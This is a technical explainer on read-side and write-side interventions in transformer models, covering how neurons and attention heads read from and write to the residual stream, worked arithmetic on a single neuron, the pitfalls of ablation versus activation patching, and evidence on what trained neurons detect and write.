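# Read-side and write-side interventions on transformer components

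## How transformer components read from and write to the residual stream

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Each layer in its stack has attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that works on each position separately. Heads and neurons detect a pattern in a vector of numbers that the whole model shares, then add a vector of their own to that shared vector.

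Suppose a neuron fires on hostile text and, when it fires, makes an insult more likely as the next word. A developer who wants a politer model could use a read-side intervention, which changes when the neuron fires, so that hostile text no longer activates it. The developer could instead use a write-side intervention, which leaves the firing unchanged but alters how the neuron affects the next word. Either edit might stop the insult, but the read-side edit also removes anything else the neuron contributed on hostile text, while the write-side edit changes the neuron's output on every text that activates it, hostile or not.

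### The residual stream

Most work on this subject relies on the description of transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). For each token position, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token. In each layer, the attention heads add their outputs to the stream, and then the MLP adds its own. At any depth, the stream is therefore the embedding plus everything earlier components have written to it. Its width ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

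Because components only add to the stream, what one writes stays there until a later component adds its negative. This also lets researchers calculate from the weights alone how strongly one component responds to another. For two neurons, this is roughly the dot product of the earlier neuron's output weights and the later neuron's input weights, which measures how much the two vectors point in the same direction.

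Some evidence suggests that this calculation tracks what happens in a running model. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) asked four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for a little over half of the verdict. They disturbed those neurons and measured how 81 later units responded. The size of the response correlated with the alignment of the weights at 0.55 to 0.82, depending on the model. The alignment measure has no sign and ignores indirect routes, so it can rank connections but cannot predict the direction of a unit's effect.

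In most modern models, each block reads a normalised copy of the residual stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the two usual forms of normalisation. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. RMSNorm, which Llama models use, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. For most purposes, researchers fold the learned scale into the next weight matrix and treat the division as a constant. The division still matters for interventions because it depends on the size of the whole stream, so adding a large vector in one direction shrinks every other direction in the input to later components.

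After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one column $U_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because the final stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum if the final normalisation is held fixed, and each component makes its own direct contribution to it.

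*DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes models whose residual stream is widened into several parallel copies. Learned maps combine the copies into one input for each layer, spread the layer's output back over them, and mix them in between. Each layer still takes in one vector and puts out one vector, so its read and write weights remain well defined. But the maps vary with the input, and a dot product of two neurons' weights no longer gives the full connection between them. The MLPs in these models are also mixtures of experts. A router picks which groups of neurons run on each token, and a neuron in a group that does not run writes nothing, whatever is in the stream.

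### Neurons, plain and gated

In the original design, an MLP has two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them. Leaving out bias terms, its output is a sum over neurons:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i\, w_i, \qquad a_i = f(r_i \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the normalised stream at one position. The read vector $r_i$ holds neuron $i$'s input weights, and its dot product with $x$ measures how strongly the neuron's pattern is present. The function $f$ turns this dot product into the activation $a_i$. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. The activation then scales the write vector $w_i$, which holds the neuron's output weights. The write vector is the same for every input, so the input changes only how much of it the neuron adds.

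The formula also gives a quick way to label what a neuron writes. The neuron's direct contribution to the logit of token $t$ is $a_i\,(w_i \cdot U_t)$, before the final normalisation. Vocabulary projection computes $w_i \cdot U_t$ for every token and lists the highest and lowest scores. It needs no input text, because a positive activation does not change the order of the list. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, used it to compare what neurons write with the text that activates them.

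But this projection assumes that a middle layer represents words in the same directions as the last layer, which Geva and colleagues themselves call naive. It also ignores what later components do with the write. Ahmad and colleagues picked out units whose projections featured words for truth or falsity, and found that some had no effect on the model's true-or-false verdict while others pushed against it.

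Many current models use gated neurons, which have two read vectors. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, introduced several versions of them to the transformer MLP. The activation becomes a product:

$$a_i = f(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x)$$

The nonlinear function is applied only to the input's dot product with the gate vector $g_i$, not to its dot product with the linear input vector $u_i$. A gated MLP has three weight matrices instead of two, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons per layer from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the comparison fair. The best gated version still predicted held-out text better than ReLU, with a log-perplexity of 1.633 against 1.677 (lower is better). Shazeer offered no explanation for the gain. Llama and OLMo models use a gated MLP with Swish, and Gemma models use one with GELU; both functions are similar to ReLU but smooth.

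Gating changes how one should interpret a write vector. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) points out that a gated activation can be strongly negative. This happens when the gate is open and $u_i \cdot x$ is negative, and the neuron then subtracts its write vector from the stream. Flipping the signs of both $u_i$ and $w_i$ also leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. A gated neuron whose projection lists insults at the top may therefore promote insults or suppress them. To find out which, one has to check the sign of its activation on the text in question.

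Another difficulty is that neurons rarely have only one function. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Models appear to use superposition, storing more features than they have neurons or dimensions, so features overlap and one neuron helps represent several. Neighbouring neurons may then cancel part of what a neuron writes, so a neuron can have a large activation and still contribute little to its layer's net output. *RACE* (2026), a method for estimating what neurons do consistently, takes this into account.

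For this reason, some researchers work with groups of neurons instead. Like a single neuron, a group has a direction it reads from the residual stream and a direction it writes to it. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), a paper on erasing knowledge from models, starts from a weighted set of neurons that jointly represent a feature. Passing the set through the MLP's input weights gives the direction in the stream that most activates the set, and passing it through the output weights gives the direction the set writes.

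### Attention heads

An attention head takes information from the streams at earlier positions and its own, and writes it to the stream at the current position. Its output at position $i$ is

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The query matrix $W_Q$ and key matrix $W_K$ produce the attention pattern $A$, a set of weights that fixes how much the head takes from each position. The value matrix $W_V$ extracts content from those positions and the output matrix $W_O$ writes it to the stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two parts are separable. One could run a model, record its attention patterns, and run it again with the patterns frozen. Each head would then be a simple linear map from what it takes in to what it writes.

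This separation creates a limitation that shows up in small models. If a single head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The head can attend to "keep" from either "in" or "at", but what it then writes depends only on "keep".

The value matrix is hard to classify because it takes the stream as its input, as the query and key matrices do, but affects what a head moves rather than where the head moves it from. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning*, address this by sorting a model's matrices into three tiers. Query and key matrices are direct reads. Value matrices and the MLP's input matrices (both of them, in a gated MLP) are internal reads, because what they extract returns to the stream only through another matrix. The output matrices of attention and the MLP are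 writes.

A layer can read from and write to different directions. *Which the Eye Fears* (Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues, 2026) examines the five to ten stream coordinates per model that take on enormous values and keep them through most of the network. In three Llama models and one Qwen model, the query, value and MLP input matrices gave these coordinates less weight than nearly all others, though the result was much weaker for the key matrices. Both attention and MLP layers wrote more to these coordinates than to ordinary ones. A large change to these coordinates can therefore have little direct effect on later layers.

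### Where an intervention can act

For any one component there are five places to intervene.

| Place | What changes | Side |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The stream as this component sees it | Read |
| Read weights | $r_i$, or $g_i$ and $u_i$; in a head, $W_Q$, $W_K$ or $W_V$ | Read |
| Activation | The number $a_i$; in a head, the pattern $A$ | Between |
| Write weights | $w_i$; in a head, $W_O$ | Write |
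| Output | The vector the component adds to the stream | Write |

Setting a neuron's activation intervenes between its read and write sides. The neuron no longer responds to its input, and the chosen value scales its whole write vector, so this method cannot remove an insult from that vector and keep the rest.

Whether an intervention is read-side or write-side also depends on the component being considered. A neuron's output is part of the input to every later component, so a write-side change to the neuron is a read-side change for those components.

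Weight edits persist for every future input, while changes to activations last only as long as someone applies them. The two methods can also identify different components as important. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Weight Patching* that a component may look decisive in a running model only because it gathers or amplifies signals from earlier layers, when the ability itself is stored elsewhere. To test where an ability is stored, they copy one component's weights from a specialised model into its base model. For a gated neuron, they copy both read vectors and the write vector. For a head, they copy only the query and output weights, because in many models several heads share their key and value matrices, and editing a shared matrix would affect all of those heads.

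Four operations come up again and again in this literature:

- **Zero ablation** sets an activation or an output to zero, which removes everything the component writes. Zero is not always a neutral value. Take a neuron with an activation of 4 on true statements and 2 on false ones. Zeroing it on a true statement pushes it well past its usual value for a false one. Ahmad and colleagues make this point in general form: zero ablation, and substitutes such as the average activation, disturb a neuron's signal by an amount that varies from prompt to prompt.
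- **Activation patching** replaces an activation with its value from another input, or from another model on the same input. If the behaviour changes to match, the component carries information that matters for it.
- **Directional erasure** removes a single direction $u$, a vector of length one, by projection. For a read vector this gives $r - (r \cdot u)\,u$, and for a whole write matrix $W - uu^\top W$. In Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, the researchers apply it to parts of a single neuron's weights. One can also erase the direction from the stream itself while the model runs.
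- **Steering** adds a chosen vector to the stream while the model runs and leaves the weights alone. Researchers often obtain the vector by subtracting the average activations on one group of examples from those on a contrasting group.

### Three meanings of "key"

The word "key" is confusing here because it names three different objects. Geva and colleagues describe an MLP as a memory in which each neuron is one entry, with its read vector as the key and its write vector as the value. Both vectors are fixed weights. The model they studied had a residual stream 1,024 numbers wide and 4,096 neurons per layer, so each layer had 4,096 keys of 1,024 numbers each.

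Work on editing facts uses the word "key" differently. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats only the MLP's output matrix as the memory. The key is the full list of a layer's neuron activations on a given input, and the value is the vector that the output matrix returns for it. In a layer of the size above, the key would have 4,096 numbers and would change with the text.

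In attention, a key is the vector $W_K x_j$, which the model computes at each position and compares with a query. Meng and colleagues say in a footnote that their keys are unrelated to these. Their method inserts a new "key–value pair" into a layer, but it changes only the output matrix. It is therefore a write-side edit and leaves the neurons' read vectors unchanged.

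## One neuron with numbers: what each intervention changes

Working through one neuron by hand shows how these interventions differ. Suppose four coordinates of the residual stream each have one meaning. The first is large when the user's message is hostile, and the second is large when the text is a quarrel in a novel. Raising the third makes an insult more likely as the next word, and raising the fourth makes an exclamation mark more likely. Coordinates in real models rarely have a single meaning, but the arithmetic is the same for any four perpendicular directions.

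The neuron uses ReLU and has a bias, a constant that it adds to the dot product before applying ReLU:

$$r = (1,1,0,0), \qquad b = -1, \qquad w = (0,0,2,1), \qquad a = \max(0,\; r\cdot x + b)$$

The bias works as a threshold: the neuron fires only when the first two coordinates add up to more than 1. Leaving normalisation aside for now, consider three inputs:

- A = (2, 0, 0, 0), a hostile message
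- B = (0, 2, 0, 0), a quarrel in a novel
- C = (0.5, 0, 0, 0), a mildly irritated message

On A, the dot product is 2 and the bias lowers it to 1, so the neuron adds its write vector once and the stream becomes (2, 0, 2, 1). On B, the activation is also 1, and the stream becomes (0, 2, 2, 1). On C, the dot product plus the bias is −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0, so the neuron adds nothing.

| Intervention | Added on A | Added on B | Added on C |
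|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0, 2, 1) | (0, 0, 2, 1) | nothing |
| Zero ablation | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| First coordinate removed from the read vector | nothing | (0, 0, 2, 1) | nothing |
| Third coordinate removed from the write vector | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | nothing |
| Read vector multiplied by 10 | (0, 0, 38, 19) | (0, 0, 38, 19) | (0, 0, 8, 4) |
| Write vector multiplied by 10 | (0, 0, 20, 10) | (0, 0, 20, 10) | nothing |

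### Trigger and content

Zero ablation silences the neuron on both A and B. It removes the insult, but also the exclamation mark.

Removing the first coordinate from the read vector leaves (0, 1, 0, 0). The sum on A is now −1, so the neuron does not activate, while nothing changes on B. This edit selects by trigger, since it removes everything the neuron writes, but only on hostile messages. Removing the third coordinate from the write vector selects by content, since it removes the insult on both A and B but keeps the exclamation mark.

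Neither edit can replace the other. The neuron's outputs on A and B are identical, so an edit to the output alone cannot distinguish between the two inputs. The activation is a single number that scales the whole output, so an edit to the read vector cannot remove the insult and keep the exclamation mark.

To remove the insult only on hostile messages, a developer has to change both the read side and the write side, for example by splitting the neuron in two. One copy keeps the original read vector but writes only (0, 0, 0, 1). The other reads (0, 1, 0, 0) and writes (0, 0, 2, 0). Together they add (0, 0, 0, 1) on A and the full (0, 0, 2, 1) on B.

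A read edit separates triggers less cleanly when they occur together. For example, the input (1, 1, 0, 0) represents a hostile message that quotes a quarrel. Each trigger supplies half of the dot product, and the activation is 1. After the read edit, the activation is 0, even though the quarrel is still in the text.

### Scaling

Multiplying the read vector by 10 lowers the threshold on the first two coordinates from 1 to 0.1, because the bias stays at −1. On A the activation rises from 1 to 19, rather than 10. On C it rises from 0 to 4, so a mildly irritated message now produces an insult.

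Multiplying the write vector by 10 makes the neuron's output ten times larger on A and B, but the neuron stays inactive on C. Researchers who scale up the read vectors of toxic neurons in GPT-2 therefore change which text activates them, as well as how strongly they respond.

There are three cases in which the two sides are interchangeable:

- **Full removal.** Setting the whole write vector to zero always silences a neuron. Setting the whole read vector to zero does the same here, because the bias alone gives an activation of 0. With a bias of +1, the neuron would instead fire at 1 on every input.
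- **Positive scaling of a ReLU neuron without a bias.** For any positive $c$, $\max(0, cz) = c\max(0, z)$, so it makes no difference which vector one multiplies. In the worked neuron, multiplying the bias by 10 along with the read vector restores the match: A gives 10 and C gives 0. A negative multiplier breaks it. Flipping the read vector makes the neuron fire on the opposite inputs, while flipping the write vector makes it subtract on the same ones.
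- **Scaling the linear input of a gated neuron.** The activation $f(g\cdot x)(u\cdot x)$ is proportional to $u$, so multiplying $u$ by any number, positive or negative, is the same as multiplying the write vector by it.

Scaling the gate vector has an effect that rescaling the write vector cannot reproduce, because the Swish function used in Llama models is nonlinear. Swish gives 0.73 at an input of 1 and almost exactly 10 at an input of 10, where proportional scaling would give 7.3. It gives −0.27 at −1 and almost 0 at −10. Scaling up the gate vector therefore makes the neuron switch more sharply between open and closed.

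### One reader or all of them

In a full model, many components respond to the same direction. Suppose a second neuron has the read vector (1, 0, 0, 0). Setting the first coordinate of the example neuron's read vector to zero stops that neuron from responding to hostility, but the second neuron still fires on A. To stop every component from responding to hostility, a developer has to keep it out of the residual stream.

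That means erasing the direction from everything that writes to the stream. *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering* (2024) lists the matrices: the token embedding, the positional embedding if the model has one, and the output matrices of attention and the MLPs. If the model has output biases, one has to erase the direction from those too.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) shows that this is the same as erasing the direction from the stream while the model runs. Let $\hat r$ be the direction, $x$ the stream just before some matrix $W$ writes to it, and $t$ the input to that matrix. Erasing $\hat r$ after the write gives

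$$(I - \hat r\hat r^\top)(x + Wt) = x + (W - \hat r\hat r^\top W)\,t \qquad \text{if } \hat r\cdot x = 0.$$

The right-hand side is what the edited matrix would have written. The condition holds as long as the embedding and all earlier writers have been edited in the same way, so the argument applies to each write in turn. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes that the two versions still pose different security problems. Run-time erasure needs access to a model's activations while it runs, whereas the weight edit is permanent. The paper's edit of GPT-OSS-20B, a mixture-of-experts model, changed the output matrix of every expert separately.

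Later layers can put a direction back after it is removed, so *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) took a direction found at layer 40 of an 80-layer model and projected it out at all 80 layers. The paper ran the test twice, fitting the direction on a different half of the data each time. The unwanted behaviour, which the paper calls derailing, survived in 9 completions in one run and 5 in the other. Erasing a random direction changed the wording of 42 and 44 out of 50 completions but left the behaviour in place. The fitted direction therefore carried most of the behaviour, but not all.

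Some edits cover only some of the writers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) erases a set of directions from the attention and MLP output matrices at chosen layers. The paper notes that this fully removes what those matrices add along the directions but doesn't block other routes into them. It also corrects the article it builds on, which called one such edit read-side even though the code projected the direction out of the same output matrices as the article's other edits. The mistake is easy to make because removing a direction from the writers also changes what later components can read.

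Gemma-2 models normalise an MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, so Ahmad and colleagues multiply each neuron's write vector, entry by entry, by a learned gain. The projection that erases a direction has to come after this gain. If it is applied to the raw output matrix instead, the gain can reintroduce a component along that direction.

### Normalisation

Without normalisation, erasing a direction from every reader would have the same effect as erasing it from every writer. Normalisation makes the effects differ because a direction that no component reads is still in the stream. It still adds to the stream's size, and the model divides everything else by that size.

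The worked neuron shows how much this can matter. If the four coordinates are the whole stream and each layer applies RMSNorm to its input, normalisation leaves A unchanged because its root mean square is 1. After the first neuron writes, the stream is (2, 0, 2, 1), with a root mean square of 1.5. If the next layer contains an identical copy of the neuron, the first coordinate reaches the copy as 1.33 instead of 2, and the copy's activation is only 0.33.

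When the first neuron is zero-ablated, the copy receives (2, 0, 0, 0) and its activation triples to 1, even though the first neuron's write vector has a dot product of zero with the copy's read vector. The two neurons' combined write to the insult coordinate falls from 2.67 to 2, so removing a neuron that wrote 2 lowers the total by only 0.67.

The same thing happens at the final normalisation, just before the unembedding. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derived the effect of ablating an attention head in the last layer on the logit of the correct token:

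$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are the numbers the model divides the stream by before and after the ablation, and $D$ is the head's direct contribution to the logit. Ablation usually shrinks the stream, so $S/S'$ is above 1 and every remaining contribution grows. On the tokens where one head in the small model Pythia-160M mattered most, the ratio was above 1 for 91% of tokens when the head's output was replaced with its output from unrelated text, and for all of them under zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head sometimes raised the correct token's score even though the head had been contributing positively to it.

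### Compensation by later layers

Later components can also respond directly to what an edit removes. Suppose, again ignoring normalisation, that a later neuron has read vector (1, 0, −0.5, 0), no bias, and write vector (0, 0, 1, 0). On A, with the first neuron intact, the later neuron receives (2, 0, 2, 1) and its activation is 1, so the two neurons together write 3 to the insult coordinate. If an edit removes the insult from the first neuron's write vector, the later neuron's activation rises to 2. The total therefore falls by only 1, although the edit removed 2. The read edit has the same result on A because the later neuron responds to the missing insult, whichever edit removed it.

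McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) reported this kind of compensation in language models in *The Hydra Effect*. When they ablated one attention layer, another layer made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and might be expected to encourage backups. Rushing and Nanda then found the same effect when ablating single heads on ordinary text. They measured it as the head's lost contribution to the logit minus the fall in the logit. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. The amount varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the loss.

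*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small. The prompt is "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", and three attention heads help write the answer, "Mary". When the researchers removed all three, the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits. Eight backup heads had roughly tripled their contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers also held the backup heads at their original outputs, the preference fell by a further 0.57.

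Normalisation explains only part of this, and its share depends on the setting. Rushing and Nanda put the share at possibly 30% for heads on ordinary text. Ahmad and colleagues found that it was at most 4.5% for neurons on the true-or-false task. They also note that normalisation cannot explain why some later neurons switched from opposing the model's verdict to supporting it, because it multiplies every contribution by a positive number, which leaves the sign unchanged. When Gong and colleagues repeated their test with the normalisation divisors held fixed, the backup heads' effect still grew by about 80% as much as before.

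It is less clear whether the compensating components are dormant until something fails. Gong and colleagues describe them that way, but Ahmad and colleagues argue that they respond to the first component all the time, as the later neuron in the example above does. To test this, Ahmad and colleagues gradually moved the main verdict neurons from their normal values to their values on the opposite statement. If a component switches on only after a failure, its response should stay flat and then jump, but the responses were close to straight lines. Of the 81 later units, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those counteracted the change. One Gemma-2 neuron went from lowering the verdict by 2.1 logits to raising it by 1.1.

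Ahmad and colleagues also tested ten heads on the GPT-2 name task. Seven followed the straight-line pattern, and all seven counteracted the change. The backup heads that Gong and colleagues measured contributed 0.57 before any ablation, so as a group they were not fully inactive. The evidence for a constant response is therefore fairly strong on these two tasks, but neither requires the model to write more than one word.

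If training continues after an edit to one reader, the other readers may also adjust and offset part of the edit. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found evidence for this when they trained versions of a 1.28-billion-parameter Llama model in which one set of read matrices could not learn to ignore the stream's few enormous coordinates. When they constrained the attention value matrices, the query and MLP input matrices still largely ignored those coordinates, and the enormous values remained. When they constrained the MLP input matrices instead, the largest value fell from about 2,270 to 681, but attention still largely ignored the coordinates.

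### Patching measures a contrast, ablation a level

Activation patching and ablation are both common tests of whether a component matters, but they measure different quantities. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, gives the exact difference for a simplified model. Component $i$ adds $\alpha_i(x)\,v_i$ to the stream, and a linear readout turns the stream into a single score. Let $\beta_i$ be the readout of $v_i$. The two interventions on a receiving input $x_B$, with the patch taken from a donor input $x_A$, then change the score by

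$$\text{patch: } \beta_i\,[\alpha_i(x_A) - \alpha_i(x_B)], \qquad \text{ablation: } -\beta_i\,\alpha_i(x_B).$$

A patch measures how much the component differs between the two inputs. Ablation measures how much it was contributing in the first place.

In the worked neuron, let the readout be the insult coordinate, so $\beta = 2$. Zero-ablating the neuron on B lowers the readout by 2. Patching its activation on B with its value from A changes nothing, since both are 1, so a researcher who ran only this test might wrongly conclude that the neuron had nothing to do with insults. Patching its activation on A with its value from C gives the same result as zero ablation, but only because its activation on C is 0.

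The error can also go the other way. Khemais constructs a case with two components, each contributing −0.5 to the score on the receiving input and 1 on the donor. The sign of the score determines the answer, and the receiving input's score is −1. Patching either component raises the score to 0.5 and flips the answer. Ablating either one raises it only to −0.5, which leaves the answer unchanged. Each component therefore looks decisive under patching but dispensable under ablation, even though no later layer has compensated for the ablation.

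Khemais found a similar pattern in a small transformer trained to look up values by key. In half of the queries, the key was written in a simple code that the network had to decode first. Patching the output of the first MLP from one kind of query to the other moved the score by slightly more than the full difference between the two kinds, and flipped the answer 85% of the time. Ablating the weights at the same place still left 57% of the answers correct.

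These formulas assume that the rest of the network responds linearly. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that when it does not, a component's measured effect also depends on which prompt is patched. For example, say one component writes 1 to the first coordinate on a reference prompt and another writes 1 to the second, while neither writes anything on a comparison prompt. The worked neuron fires at 1 on the reference prompt. Removing the first component's write lowers the activation to 0, so the component appears to account for all of it. Adding that write to the comparison prompt gives 1 − 1 = 0, so the component appears to have no effect. The gap of 1 between these two estimates is an interaction between the components. It disappears if everything downstream is affine (linear apart from a constant), and it tends to be small when the two prompts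 are nearly the same.

The two directions of patching ranked GPT-2 small's heads almost identically (a correlation of 0.996) on subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ by one word. On the name task in GPT-2 medium, where the prompts are less similar, the correlation was as low as 0.15. Scores for single components can therefore be a poor guide to the effect of removing several at once. In GPT-2 small, replacing the outputs of all 144 heads hurt performance on the name task less than replacing those of the 26 heads thought to perform it.

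Zero ablation has a related problem. Ahmad and colleagues put every ablation on one scale, where +1 is the component's normal value and −1 is its value on the opposite statement. The neuron in the earlier example has an activation of 4 on true statements and 2 on false ones, so zeroing it on a true statement puts it at −3, well outside the range in which they confirmed the straight-line pattern.

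### When a write edit equals a replaced output

Researchers often test an edit by changing activations and then apply it by changing weights. Khemais proves that for a single component, the two methods give identical results at every point in the network. Say the component writes $Wc(x)$, where $c(x)$ is its internal activation and $W$ is its output matrix. Since the model computes $c(x)$ before it uses $W$, editing $W$ cannot change $c(x)$. Projecting a direction out of $W$ therefore has the same effect as projecting it out of the component's output.

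The result holds only if both routes use the same projection, the replacement applies at every token position that the weight edit affects, and everything downstream is recomputed. Under these conditions, the two routes differed by less than 0.00001 logits in Khemais's networks. When Khemais estimated the projection for one route from different data, the difference reached 6.6 logits.

The result does not apply to predictions that add up the separate effects of several components, because ablating one component can change another's activation. An attention head writes to the stream before the MLP in the same layer reads it, so ablating the head also changes what the MLP adds, while ablating only the MLP does not affect that layer's heads.

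In one of Khemais's networks, this kind of interaction accompanied a reversal of the error. Removing one head made the network decode keys that were not in code on 93% of the plain queries. Also removing the MLP in the same layer brought the plain queries back to nearly 100% correct, but the network then treated coded keys as uncoded 98% of the time. Across 39 combinations of ablated components, the additive model tended to predict the edited network's answers less accurately when the interaction was larger (a rank correlation of −0.83).

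*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) looked for the same effects in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using five versions of the name task. Patching and ablation disagreed on most of the versions, and three of the five had a measurable interaction.

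## What neurons detect and what they write in trained models

For the neuron in the worked example, each coordinate had one known meaning. In a trained model, researchers have to work out what activates a neuron and what its write vector does to the output. They can collect text on which the neuron fires strongly, or compare its weights with the unembedding and with other neurons' weights. The answers determine which triggers a read edit can separate and which effects a write edit can separate.

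### What activates a neuron and which word follows

The key–value view of the MLP comes from a study of a 16-layer model trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Geva and colleagues sampled 160 neurons, ten per layer, and computed their activations on every prefix of every sentence in the training data. (The prefixes of "Cats sleep late" are "Cats", "Cats sleep" and "Cats sleep late".) For each neuron, a graduate student in language processing read the 25 prefixes with the highest activations and described any pattern that occurred in at least three of them.

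The annotators found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. In layers 1 to 9, the patterns were mostly shallow. For example, one neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes". Topics became more common from layer 10 upwards, such as television shows for one neuron in the last layer. Some neurons combined the two kinds of pattern, such as one in layer 6 that responded to military text ending in "base" or "bases".

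Like the neuron in the worked example, these neurons have several triggers, so a read edit could in principle remove one trigger and keep the others. But the 25 examples that activate a neuron most strongly show little about the text that activates it weakly, and the neuron also writes to the residual stream on that text.

Geva and colleagues then tested whether a neuron's write vector matches its trigger. They projected each write vector onto the vocabulary and compared the top token with the token that followed the neuron's strongest trigger. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but the match rate climbed from layer 11, reaching 3.5%. A token drawn at random from the vocabulary of about 270,000 would match 0.0004% of the time.

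That baseline is easy to beat, since always guessing a common word such as "the" would also do far better than a random draw. The individual cases are more convincing. One neuron in layer 15 had "part" as its top token, and 92% of its 50 strongest triggers continued with "part", as in "owing in large part". Among the 100 write vectors that gave the highest probability to a single token, 46 had a top token that came next in at least one of their neuron's 50 strongest triggers. Nearly all of these 100 vectors were in layers 11 to 16.

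The test therefore shows that some upper-layer neurons link a pattern directly to the next word. It can't rule out such a link in lower-layer neurons, because their write vectors may be unreadable through the final layer's unembedding. A lower-layer neuron may also write something that later neurons use but that doesn't itself indicate the next word.

Even in the upper layers, a single neuron rarely determines its layer's prediction. On a typical input, between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons were active. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token matched none of its neurons' top tokens. Removing a token from one write vector may therefore do little to stop the layer from predicting it.

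### Concepts in write vectors

In a follow-up study, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) checked only whether a write vector's top tokens have something in common, without comparing them with the next word. They sampled ten write vectors per layer from the same Wikipedia model and from GPT-2. Annotators looked for patterns shared by at least four of a vector's top 30 tokens. Some vectors had top tokens for units and quantities ("kg", "percent", "yards"), and others for food and drink ("coffee", "tea", "burgers").

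In the Wikipedia model, 55% of the top tokens for real write vectors belonged to such a concept, compared with 23% for random vectors of similar size. In GPT-2, the figures were 37% and 16%. People evidently find some patterns even in random lists. The annotators found concepts in every layer.

The unembedding is still useful in the lower layers, despite the near-zero match rate there. The lists contain related words, but not the ones that come next. A neuron in a lower layer may write a topic or a grammatical category, which later layers may narrow down.

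Geva and colleagues also examined how a token comes to rank first, using the ten largest contributions in each layer of a 24-layer GPT-2 model. When an MLP layer moved the model's eventual prediction into first place, these contributions raised its score by 1.3 on average. When a layer pushed the leading token down, the average contribution to that token was still slightly positive, at 0.1. Tokens mostly lose first place because neurons promote other tokens. Write vectors that promote insults are therefore a natural target for an edit, though the replacement word depends on what the other active neurons promote.

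### How many neurons have a readable meaning

Both studies relied on people to spot patterns, which people can do in almost anything. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how much this matters through a comparison with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to re-express a model's activations as a larger set of features, with only a few active at a time. Researchers often use these features in place of neurons because they expect them to have clearer meanings.

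In one test, a language model summarised the text that activates a feature, then used the summary to predict whether the feature would fire on new text. In a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, neurons scored 0.71 and autoencoder features 0.78. Keeping only the ten largest neuron activations on each token raised the neurons' score to 0.77. But a randomly initialised network scored 0.68, so most of the score evidently comes from how easy it is to describe a set of strongly activating examples. The figure of 3.6 patterns per neuron in the Wikipedia model warrants some caution for the same reason.

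One author also rated 50 randomly chosen neurons and 50 randomly chosen autoencoder features without knowing which were which, and found no clear pattern in 36 of the neurons and 35 of the autoencoder features. By this stricter standard, neurons are about as readable as autoencoder features, though most of each are unreadable. This result doesn't contradict the Wikipedia study, which used different models and criteria. Still, a developer looking for a neuron with a single clear trigger should expect to discard most candidates.

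Ye and colleagues also compared write vectors with the features of a transcoder, a network that learns to imitate an MLP layer using sparse features. Only 5.7% of the neurons closely matched a transcoder feature (cosine similarity above 0.9), and 41% had no match above 0.3. The concepts a researcher finds in a layer therefore depend heavily on whether they study neurons or transcoder features, and an edit to a transcoder feature will often have no equivalent in any single neuron.

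### Editing one concept inside a neuron

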